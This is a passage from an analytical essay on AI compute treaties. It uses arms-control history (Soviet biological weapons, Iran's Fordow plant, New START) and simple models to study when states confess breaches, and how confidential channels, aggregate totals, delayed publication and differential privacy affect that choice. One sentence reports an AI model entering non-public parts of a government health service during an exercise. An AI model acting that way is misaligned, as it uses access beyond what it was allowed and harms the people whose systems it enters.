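Less than a year after he admitted to the radar, Shevardnadze lied about a far more dangerous violation. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then built a huge research organisation, Biopreparat, to develop them under civilian cover. Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and started to describe the programme.

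Soviet officials knew what he could reveal and still chose to conceal it. The Kremlin papers in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating the outbreak and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had such weapons, and the ministry backed down. In August, after a formal American and British protest, Shevardnadze's prepared reply to the American secretary of state was "We have no biological weapons."

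Yazov's objection points to a loss that the simple model of confession omits. A state that has denied a breach for years must also admit that it lied. Suppose A loses ℓ when its old denials are exposed, whether it confesses or gets caught. With D at 2, a full penalty of 10, even odds of detection and full leniency, A loses 2 + ℓ by confessing and an average of 6 + ℓ/2 by staying silent. A will stay silent if ℓ is more than 8. Regular declarations of compliance would make lying riskier under an AI treaty, but each false one a state has signed would also make it harder to confess later. A treaty body that wants late confessions may have to forgive the false declarations as well as the breach.

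American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At one institute, officials closed the plague laboratories to the visitors, claiming a quarantine. At another, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Deputy foreign minister Grigory Berdennikov said that banned activities had gone on from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. In a joint statement with the United States and Britain that September, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes.

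The admission confirmed the main point of Pasechnik's story and added an end date, but it did not list weapons, quantities or sites. Russia agreed to let visitors into non-military laboratories but kept the military ones closed. In April 1994 the United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their own abandoned programmes. Russia offered nothing in return until October, and Kelly writes that its presentation then fell well short of what the two countries had expected. The talks petered out, and a Russian letter of April 1996 went unanswered.

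Russia protected its secrets, but this caused lasting distrust. In 2002 the United States declined to certify Russia's compliance with the convention, which hampered its own programme to reduce the danger from Russia's old weapons complex, as Rissanen (2002) reports in the same yearbook. The accusers also came under pressure to open their own sites. Gorbachev had first invited the Western experts without asking for anything in return, but by late 1990 the Soviet side expected return visits. Under the 1992 agreement, Russian inspectors went to two sites of the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. In Kelly's view, the American drug industry's anger contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a system for verifying the whole convention.

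### Fordow and the disputed North Korean admission

On 21 September 2009, Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Four days later, the American, British and French governments announced that they already knew about the plant. American officials said they had known about it for several years and would have disclosed it early in any talks with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. They thought Iran had informed the IAEA because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

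The evidence about Iran's motive is weaker than the evidence about the plant. Inter Press Service pointed out that an official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) first said the United States had "learned" that Iran knew the plant's secrecy was compromised, but later said "we believe". Iran also sent the IAEA design information for a planned power reactor on 22 September. That might mean it had decided to declare more of its programme, or that it wanted the Fordow letter to look routine.

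Iran presented its letter as voluntary cooperation. It had agreed in 2003 to report any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one, but stopped applying this rule in March 2007. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) maintains that the rule still bound Iran. Iran said the project began in the second half of 2007, but other governments claimed that design work had begun in 2006, and satellite images showed construction resuming that year. The date mattered because if Iran had decided to build the plant in 2006, failing to report it then would have broken the rule even on Iran's own reading.

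Inspectors saw the whole Fordow site in October. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, about a third as many as Iran had installed at its main plant at Natanz. The layout matched the design that other governments had given the IAEA. Iran also explained that the plant was meant to keep enrichment going if someone bombed Natanz. Much of Fordow's value lay in its secrecy, because an enemy could not bomb a plant it didn't know about, and Iran had already lost that secrecy.

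The IAEA told Iran that its letter declaring one hidden plant reduced the agency's confidence that there were no others, and asked for engineering drawings and interviews with the designers. A resolution reproduced by the United Nations (2009) expressed "serious concern" about the plant and the late notice. Yet the admission did some good, because no centrifuges had arrived and the IAEA could start regular checks before the plant opened.

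In October 2002, American officials claimed that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme, but North Korea disputed their account of the meeting. Two months later, it expelled inspectors and accelerated its nuclear work. If North Korea did admit to the programme, it may have meant the admission as a threat or as an opening bid in negotiations. Without an agreed account of what it said, the case is poor evidence of either motive.

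### Silence that hid strength, and silence that hid weakness

In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations and was not bound by the limit, but in February 1938 the three governments asked it for an assurance that it was keeping within 35,000 tons. When Japan refused, they concluded that it was building larger ships, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

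Japan's rivals were right about the breach but underestimated its size. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and Western estimates during the war generally gave it 16-inch ones. In a 1932 document that Coe and Vaynman quote, the British Admiralty had seen "no real doubt as to the facts" about how many warships a country had or how big their guns were. Its confidence was justified for the number of ships but not for the guns. Because Japan stayed silent, its rivals gave it no benefit of the doubt, but they also didn't learn how far behind their new limit would leave them.

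In the years before the American invasion of 2003, Iraq kept obstructing inspections that could have proved it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. After the war, investigators suggested that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have some. If so, admitting the truth would have revealed a weakness rather than a capability.

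Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation. They argue that Saddam feared the inspections themselves, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved that office, his palaces or similar sites, and in recordings of his meetings, officials worry about the danger to the regime. Their account explains the pattern of obstruction better than a bluff aimed at Iran does, though Saddam could have had both motives.

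Soviet records contain a clearer example of hiding weakness. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites, and it published an illustration of one at the Sary Shagan test site. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see that the claim was false. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. When Velikhov brought Americans to the site in 1989, one physicist among them called the lasers "sort of a relic". A state that has fallen behind in AI might likewise prefer to let its rivals keep suspecting a secret training run.

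### Known facts and finished programmes

| Case | What the state admitted | What rivals already knew | What was new to them | Chance of exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2004 | Enriching uranium and separating plutonium | Traces of plutonium; suspicions about the laser centre | Enrichment of up to 77% | High once inspectors could take samples | Criticism without a penalty; a pretext for North Korea |
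| Soviet radar, 1989 | A breach of the ABM Treaty | Location, orientation and purpose | Almost nothing | Already exposed | Demolition and easier arms talks |
| Russia, 1992 | Banned biological work until March 1992 | Much of the civilian side, from a defector | Official confirmation and an end date | Partly exposed; military sites still hidden | Visits, deadlock and lasting distrust |
| Iran, 2009 | A plant under construction, but no breach | Location and design | The stated purpose and opening date | Near certain | Inspection, censure and more suspicion |
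| Japan, 1938 | Nothing | Signs of oversized battleships | Its refusal to deny them | High for the breach, low for its size | A higher limit for its rivals |
| Iraq, before 2003 | No weapons, but it blocked full proof | Its earlier programmes | Little that they believed | No current weapons to find | Invasion |

All four admissions came when rivals already knew much of what had happened or were about to find out more. The South Korean experiments were over, the Soviet Union had stopped building the radar, and Russia said it had closed its weapons programme, while only Iran meant to finish the project it admitted to.

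This is roughly what the confession inequality predicts, since D is small when a rival already knows the facts. But the Soviet Union waited six years after the satellite found its radar, even though exposure was certain and D was close to zero. Under the model, it should have confessed at once. Moscow delayed partly because it hoped to trade compliance for concessions, which gave it an incentive to hold out as long as the United States might offer them. A treaty that rewards confessions too generously could encourage similar bargaining.

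None of these confessions gave a rival a valuable method that it lacked. South Korea's laser results came closest, but there is no sign that North Korea gained anything technical from them. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what a state would do if confessing meant giving up a two-year lead. The nearest evidence is what governments refused to reveal, as when Russia kept its military biological sites closed even after admitting to the programme.

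The cases also cannot show how often states confess. Historians can count the breaches that governments admitted and those that someone else discovered, but not the ones that stayed secret. Suppose historians know of ten breaches that governments never admitted. If half of all such breaches eventually come to light, there were about 20 of them. If only one in ten does, there were about 100. Nobody knows the true discovery rate, and the four confessions provide no evidence of it.

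The gap probably also distorts the pattern. If a government quietly confessed to one rival and both sides kept the secret, the confession would be missing from the record, and a state might handle a breach with a high D this way. Much of what is known about Soviet thinking comes from the papers that Katayev kept, which reached an American archive. Few other governments have left comparable evidence of the confessions they discussed and rejected.

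### What carries over to AI

An over-limit training run resembles Biopreparat more than it resembles the radar. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. The American and British visitors had the same difficulty at institutes that could make either vaccines or weapons, and Kelly thought information from defectors was crucial to reaching firm conclusions. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be hardest to accept where the banned activity is quick, resembles civilian work and shares a building with other secrets, all of which are true of a training run.

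South Korea's admission supports requiring regular declarations. The country had refused visits and denied the uranium work for more than a year, then confessed when it had to sign a declaration that inspectors could check. The board said the case showed that the Additional Protocol was useful. But the inspectors could find microscopic particles of plutonium 15 years after the experiment, and nobody has an equivalent tool for detecting a training run whose records a laboratory has erased.

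The delays in these confessions are discouraging, since South Korea reported its enrichment four years late and its plutonium work 22 years late. If the value of A's secret starts at 40 and halves every year, as in the earlier example, it falls to 2.5 after four years. A would then lose little by confessing, but it would have had the model for those four years. Fordow is the only case in which inspectors arrived before the forbidden project was complete, and Iran probably reported the plant when it did only because other governments had found it. To stop a 100-day training run, other governments would have to find it within weeks.

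Physical remedies would also achieve less after a breach of an AI treaty. The Soviet Union could demolish its radar, and the IAEA could put seals on South Korea's equipment. Even in South Korea, the institute went on developing lasers that could be suitable for enriching uranium, and its scientists kept their knowledge, as A's engineers would after deleting their model.

South Korea explained itself to a 35-member board on which it had many friends, but under an AI treaty, B would help judge A's confession. A could respond as Moscow did and demand to inspect B's laboratories in return. B's AI companies would probably resist as hard as Pfizer did, and B might decide to ask A fewer questions.

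## Confidential channels and who is at the other end

A could admit the breach through a confidential channel, where named recipients receive the admission and do not publish it. How much this helps A depends mostly on whether B is one of those recipients.

### The rules a channel needs

Suppose A is willing to give dates, chip numbers and test scores, the fifth and sixth statements on its list, as long as few people see them. The treaty first has to name those people, who could be one senior official, a small panel, or the whole staff of a technical body.

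A confidential channel also needs rules on what recipients may record. A recipient who reads the test scores in a guarded room and leaves with a page of notes can give away much less than one who takes a copy. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes this approach to planned training runs. Staff can review a developer's code and data on site under supervision, a log records what they open, and inspectors may not carry storage devices out of the building.

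A third rule covers whom the recipients may tell. Intelligence services commonly follow a principle called originator control, which requires an agency that receives a secret to get the supplier's permission before passing it on. If a treaty body did the same, it would need A's consent before sharing A's information with B. The last rule covers what the body publishes, which could be nothing, only the fact that a breach occurred, or the full story after some years.

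Keeping the admission from the public spares A embarrassment at home and abroad and gives other states less reason to copy the breach. Keeping it from B protects A's capability. A channel can keep the admission from the public without keeping it from B.

The earlier model of confession gives an idea of what each is worth. Suppose that public embarrassment harms A by 10, the same as the full penalty, and that a concealed breach becomes public if anyone discovers it. The table shows how likely detection must be before A would confess under full leniency, where D is again the disclosure cost.

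| How A confesses | D = 2 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| In public | 55% | 83% |
| Privately, to B | 9% | 67% |

Privacy from the public makes a confession much more likely if A has little to hide from B, but it helps only slightly if A would be giving up a two-year lead, because A fears disclosure to B.

### Private talks between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed suspected breaches and other questions about compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty of 1972 created. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a small staff, and the two delegations met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva. Either side could also volunteer information to build confidence. The proceedings were private, and neither side could publish them unless both commissioners agreed.

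The commission heard at least one genuine admission. Under another agreement of 1972, the Soviet Union could add submarine missiles above a certain number only if it dismantled older launchers on schedule. By March 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 launchers for land-based missiles. American officials had noticed and were preparing to complain, but the Soviet delegation acknowledged the delay first. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines with the replacement missiles would begin sea trials until then. According to a 1978 State Department account, the Soviet Union kept both promises.

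In this case the Soviet Union admitted the breach to its rival, the United States, and lost almost nothing by doing so. American satellites could count the launchers anyway, and admitting that it was behind on demolishing them revealed no new weapon. Because the admission was private, the two sides could agree on a remedy without a public quarrel.

The commission did less well with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Americans raised it there in 1983 and got the same denial that Moscow gave in public. The Soviet government had this private channel throughout the six years before it admitted the breach, so the delay must have had causes other than the lack of one.

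### A technical body that passes everything on

In the 2025 draft, an international technical body acts as an intermediary between the United States and China. One clause requires it to protect commercial, security and state secrets, but a later clause in the same article requires it to give both governments everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The protection therefore doesn't apply to the two governments best able to use a state's secrets.

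An admission by China therefore goes to the United States, and vice versa. An admission by a third country goes to both. The technical body thus gives the two leading states some privacy from the public but hardly any from each other.

B might still not receive everything. Under another article, states gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, though the body may give them a summary of its test results. This seems to conflict with the rule against withholding information, and the draft does not specify which clause prevails. Code and data that staff have only viewed on site may not count as information the body has received. B would probably get most or all of A's first six statements, but perhaps not the seventh.

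Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect the United States and China to insist on verifying each other's compliance with their own analysts. If a body filtered the information it passed on, each power would have to trust that body's word, as it would with the trusted intermediaries discussed later. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information, and count this among the drawbacks of their proposal.

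The draft also limits what B could lawfully do with A's secret. It restricts research that would make training much more efficient, and it allows training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. Unless the technical body approved A's better method, B could not openly use it for a large run. This lowers D for as long as B obeys the treaty. If the treaty collapsed, B would have the method and no reason to hold back, so A's estimate of D depends on how long it expects the treaty to last.

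Even the public may learn the details in some cases. The head of the technical body may publish them if doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. And if B responds with sabotage or a military strike, it must, as soon as security permits, publicly identify the activities and assets it targeted.

### The channel announced in September 2026

The two governments that would lead this coalition have agreed on a much more modest channel of their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced the agreement.

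*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to AI incidents and covers the channel in one sentence. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) says the Chinese statement gives few details.

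In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle is for commanders and does not help an official decide whether to send an alert.

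On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists these gaps and cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The announcements also leave open whether the recipient may use what it learns to improve its own systems, the question A would care about most.

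A channel also needs someone to answer it. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides should designate contact points and agree on how to classify incidents. Another analyst pointed out that the plan leaves out private companies, whose staff would often be the first to see that something had gone wrong.

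### Reporting an incident and admitting a breach

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or escapes control. A breach is an action that a treaty forbids. A's laboratory could commit a breach without an incident by exceeding the limit and then locking the model away, while a model well within the limit could cause an incident by breaking into a foreign network.

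The incentives for reporting an incident also differ from those for admitting a breach. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, the United States would have good reason to call Beijing quickly, because Chinese investigators might find the intrusion themselves and take it for espionage. A state usually gains nothing by admitting an over-limit run to its rival, which may never find out otherwise. Frequent use of the incident channel would therefore be weak evidence that the same governments would confess to breaches.

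An incident channel might not cover A's case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law, mostly require companies to report an AI incident only if it has caused harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. An over-limit run that caused no harm would probably not count under either law, or under a US–China definition borrowed from them.

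Gomez and colleagues propose that some events trigger an international alert before anyone comes to harm. Their list includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a government must report any case of smallpox. An over-limit run is not on their list, but a treaty could add it. A's officials would then not have to argue about whether the run had been dangerous.

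### Adding the chance of a leak to the model

A channel that B does not share can still leak. Let q be the leak probability, the chance that B learns the content of a confidential admission. As before, p is the detection probability, S the full penalty and s the reduced one. A's choice becomes

expected cost of silence = p(S + D)

expected cost of a confidential confession = s + qD

Under full leniency, A confesses if

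p > qD / (D + S)

With D = 40 and S = 10, the threshold is 80% if a leak is certain, the same as for a public confession. If the probability of a leak, q, is 0.25, the threshold falls to 20%. Since D/(D + S) is always less than 1, A should confess whenever discovery is at least as likely as a leak, however valuable its secret is. A treaty body cannot observe D, so it is useful that A's decision depends less on it.

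The inequality assumes that B can learn the secret only through a leak once A has confessed. But B's spies may go on searching and find the laboratory without any help from the treaty body. If their chance of success is still p, B learns the secret with probability p + q − pq, and the condition for confessing becomes

p / (1 − p) > qD / S

At q = 0.25 and D = 40, the threshold is then 50% instead of 20%. The two conditions are extremes, and the true threshold should lie between them. Some of the original p came from the treaty body's own inspections, which can no longer surprise A after it has confessed, and a halted run is harder to find than one still using electricity.

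| Leak probability | D = 2, B finds nothing by itself | D = 40, B finds nothing by itself | D = 40, B's spies do as well as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 29% |
| 25% | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 8% | 40% | 67% |
| 100% | 17% | 80% | 80% |

A reasonably secure channel helps in every column. It helps most when the secret is valuable and the chance of detection is modest, which is where leniency alone could do the least.

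### How the secret gets out

If n people know about the admission and each has an independent chance r of giving it away, then

q = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking, the probability of a leak is about 5% with five people and about 26% with 30. South Korea's case went to the IAEA's 35-member board. If five officials in each member's government read such a report, 175 people would know and the probability of a leak would be 83%.

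Some recipients are more likely than others to tell B. An international body would employ citizens of B, some of whom may feel more loyal to their own government than to their employer. If one of the 30 has an even chance of telling B, q rises from 26% to 63%. A treaty could let A object to particular recipients, much as the 2025 draft lets an inspected state approve the members of an inspection team. Storing the account on a computer network adds a risk that does not depend on how many people read it. If B has a 10% chance of breaking into the body's network, q is 14% even if only five people know. A would therefore be wise to deliver its account on paper.

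B may also notice what A does next. A has to halt the run, so the halls used for it may draw less power. A may dismiss the laboratory's director, and inspectors may arrive. American intelligence saw something like this in 1975, when the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking missiles in tests, and the activity soon stopped. If B has a 30% chance of noticing A's response and correctly guessing the reason, q for a channel with 30 recipients is about 48% instead of 26%. Under the simpler inequality, the threshold at D = 40 rises from 21% to 39%. These figures overstate the danger a little, since someone who sees a laboratory close doesn't learn its test scores.

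A could disguise the halt by giving the chips ordinary work, such as serving customers, but it would have to be careful because the 2025 draft forbids deliberate concealment that impedes other states' satellites and sensors. It would be safer for the treaty body to visit every large data centre often and unpredictably, so that a visit after a confession looked like any other.

The channel does not have to protect the secret forever. If D starts at 40 and halves each year, as in the earlier example, A loses only 10 from a leak after two years. A body that could not keep a secret for a decade could still be useful to A if it kept one until B's laboratories had mostly caught up.

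### Better protection and more intelligence

Some evidence suggests that governments share more with an international body that can protect what they tell it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied intelligence that states gave to the IAEA about suspected nuclear violations. States often want to expose a violation but fear revealing how they learned of it, for example through an agent or an intercepted call. Using new data on these disclosures and an analysis of all cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell.

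The states in this study were reporting on others. A government that passes on a satellite image of a rival's secret plant wants the agency to act on it, and risks exposing only its source. A state that confesses will be the target of any action the agency takes, so it risks a penalty as well as its secret. The finding supports the general idea that protection encourages disclosure, but it is weak evidence of how many confessions a secure channel would attract.

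Confidentiality may matter more for p than for q. If B and other states trust the technical body with their intelligence, they will tell it about more breaches, and p, A's chance of being caught, will rise. For a channel with q at 0.4 and D at 40, the threshold under the simpler inequality is 32%. A government that puts its chance of detection at 25% would stay silent, but it would confess if tip-offs raised that chance to 35%. A treaty body that keeps secrets well could therefore obtain more confessions, even from states that had never trusted it with their own secrets.

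### Who is reassured by a secret admission

A secret confession cannot reassure states that never hear of it. If they know that a confidential channel exists, they may also trust a clean public record less, because the body may have forgiven breaches without publishing them. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complained similarly in 1985, describing the Standing Consultative Commission as a carpet under which Soviet violations had disappeared. The State Department had answered earlier accusations of Soviet cheating in a 1978 account, but only by disclosing some of the two sides' private discussions.

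Lax enforcement would be a particular danger under the 2025 draft. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself. Each would know of the other's breaches, and the two could agree to overlook them while holding everyone else to the limit. Carnegie and Carson see a related problem in the nuclear case, where confidential intelligence gives the states that supply it a subtle influence over the agency and conflicts with the ideal of transparency.

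Part of the objection undervalues secrecy. If A confesses on day 30 of a 100-day training run and inspectors watch the laboratory stop the run and erase the partly trained model, the oversized model never exists, whether or not a third country hears about it. Reassuring other states is a separate benefit, and a treaty that insisted on it in every case would lose some confessions that could have stopped a run in time.

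The worry about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because the people who could check the treaty body's decisions could also leak. The added risk from including a few of them seems acceptable. Adding ten auditors from other states to the 30 recipients would raise q from 26% to 33% and the threshold at D = 40 from 21% to 26%. A few states that expect to escape detection would no longer confess, but two powers would find it much harder to forgive each other in private. The body could also publish a full account after four years, by which time the secret would have lost most of its value. Officials who knew that historians would soon read the file would have some reason to enforce the rules.

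Confidentiality could also depend on what A does after it confesses. The US Environmental Protection Agency is lenient only if violators correct the problem promptly. A treaty body could likewise keep A's secret only if A halts the run and surrenders the model by a fixed date, and otherwise tell the other parties. With D at 40, that threat would be four times as large as the full penalty. But it would work only if the deadline were realistic, since a government that doubted it could control its laboratory in time would be safer saying nothing.

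## What aggregated reporting can hide when only a few states are racing

A treaty body could also give everyone less precise information about A's breach. In aggregated reporting, the body publishes totals, ranges or counts across states, so no single state's figure appears. Census offices do the same when they publish a town's average income without revealing what any resident earns.

Aggregation protects A from B only if B can't get the details some other way. Under the 2025 draft, the technical body passes everything to the United States and China, so if A and B were those two states, an aggregated public report would hide the breach from everyone except B. Aggregation therefore requires a body that keeps each state's report confidential. Cryptographers can also compute a joint total without anyone seeing the separate figures, but B can draw the same conclusions from the total no matter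 how the parties calculate it.

### Subtracting from a total

Suppose the body publishes the combined training compute of all over-limit runs in a year, and the total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If A and B are the only parties and B had no such runs, B knows that the whole total is A's. Only outsiders can't tell which state broke the limit.

Extra parties help conceal who committed a breach only if they could plausibly have committed it themselves. Suppose the treaty has five parties, but only A and B can train at the frontier, and B knows from trade figures that each of the other three has about 100 H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a state with 100 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit and more than three years to perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP. B can therefore rule out all three and again knows A's exact figure.

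The body could instead publish a total for all training, legal and illegal. Suppose this total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP over 100 days, of which B performed 4.4 × 10^24 in several legal runs. The three small states could have added at most about 10^24 between them, so A's share is between 3.6 and 4.6 × 10^24. A could have reached that with one illegal run or with five legal runs of 0.8 × 10^24 each. The total hides A's breach only because it doesn't report whether any breach occurred. If the total had been steady at 5 × 10^24 in earlier periods, B could also infer from the jump roughly when to look for something unusual.

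### What the public learned from New START

The United States and Russia published totals for 12 years under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), usually called New START. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Twice a year, they gave each other detailed data, down to an identification number for each launcher. Each could publish most of the data on its own forces, but only three totals for the other side's forces unless both agreed to release more.

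The treaty thus hid details from the public but gave them to the rival, the reverse of what A needs. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) also lists the two countries separately, with 812 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States and 494 for Russia. A single combined figure of 1,306 would have hidden the split from the public, but either government could have subtracted its own count to find the other's.

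Outsiders could sometimes work out the missing numbers by subtraction too. The first New START release listed 882 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen subtracted the 450 land-based missiles and 288 submarine missiles he already knew about, which left 144 bombers. He then checked this against the total of 1,800 warheads. He estimated that the missiles carried 1,652, which left 148 for the bombers. The treaty counted one warhead per bomber, so his estimate was off by only four. But fewer than half of the 144 bombers had nuclear missions, and the rest counted only because they still carried some of the equipment for them. Kristensen's count was correct under the treaty but overstated the nuclear bomber force that the United States planned to use.

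He could infer much less from the Russian figures. Russia's total had fallen from 630 in July 2009 to 521, but he couldn't see which missiles had gone because the new treaty's public data had no breakdown by type. In a later release, according to FAS's *New START Data*, Russia had added 29 warheads while losing five missiles or bombers, and again nobody outside the two governments could tell where the change had happened. These totals revealed far more about the United States than about Russia because the United States had already declassified most of the components. B's intelligence service probably knows at least as much about A's data centres as Kristensen knew about American missiles.

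A pooled two-state total also ends when either state stops reporting. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States still published its own figures that May, with "not provided" in the Russian column, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 20* reported. If the treaty had pooled the figures, the total would have been the American figure alone. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations on new limits that month.

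### Counts and bands

The body could leave out the compute and report only that there was one over-limit training run that year. If the treaty has only two parties, B can still tell that the run was A's, as long as it is sure that none of its own laboratories did it. If B supervises its laboratories poorly, it may have to search them first.

With five parties, a state can use outside knowledge to work out who broke the limit with almost as much certainty. Suppose B thought A had a 5% chance of breaking the limit in a given year, and each of the three small states had a 0.1% chance. If the body reports one breach and it wasn't B's, B can be about 95% sure it was A's.

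A count still hides how large A's run was and how good the model is, so B can't work out that A's methods are, say, ten times as efficient as its own. Suppose this lowers A's loss from the disclosure in a confession from 40 to 2, while if caught A would still lose the full 40, plus a penalty of 10. Under full leniency, A would then confess if it thought the chance of detection was above 4%, compared with 80% for a full public confession. The 4% figure is optimistic, since B's spies would now know which country to search. If they had an even chance of finding out the rest, the threshold would be 42%.

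If the body reports a band instead of an exact figure, such as one run of between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the corrected scaling law predicts that A's model has a loss between 1.96 and 1.91. The exact figure gives 1.93, so the band hides very little about how well A's model predicts text. It hides more about A's efficiency. If B also obtains the test scores and knows that its own equivalent model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, it can conclude that A's methods are between 4 and 40 times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, B would know that it was between 1.3 and 3.4 years behind.

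A band from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would leave even that in doubt. But other states would be unable to tell whether A's laboratory had miscounted slightly or run a crash programme, and those two cases call for very different responses.

### Publishing late

Delay works because AI capabilities date quickly, and A's tenfold lead in efficiency would be nearly gone after two years. With D starting at 40 and halving every year, as before, publication after t years costs A only 40 × 2^(−t). If B learns nothing in the meantime and the full penalty is 10, A confesses under full leniency when

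p > 2^(−t) × 40 / 50

The threshold falls from 80% with immediate publication to 40% with a delay of one year, 20% with two years and 5% with four.

The delay has to come after the treaty body hears about the run, or inspectors will be too late to halt it.

Late publication is dangerous if the run doesn't stop. In Gan's model, the trailing country can catch up with the paused leader in 12 months, so a notice published after two years would come a year too late. Other countries would also need to know at once if someone had stolen the AI model.

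If the body reports every January on the previous year, a breach that A admits in December becomes public within weeks, while one admitted in January stays private for a year. A government that discovers a breach in December would also have a reason, then, to wait until January to admit it. The body could avoid this by publishing each breach a fixed time after it is admitted.

### Adding random noise

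Statisticians have a method that defeats subtraction. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), adds a random number to a statistic before publication. The noise has to be large enough that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one party had reported something different. For every possible result y,

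P(y with A's report) ≤ e^ε × P(y without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The privacy parameter ε sets how strong the protection is, and a smaller ε is stronger. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so by Bayes' rule, if B had put the chance that A broke the limit at 10%, the published figure could raise it to no more than about 15%. This is true even if B knows every other state's report.

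The amount of noise depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that any one state can change the statistic. If the body counts the states that broke the limit, each state changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, here 1/0.5 = 2, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

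That is larger than any count the treaty is likely to produce. The table shows how often each true count would lead to each published figure after rounding.

| True count | Published as 0 or less | Published as 1 | Published as 2 | Published as 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 15% | 9% | 14% |
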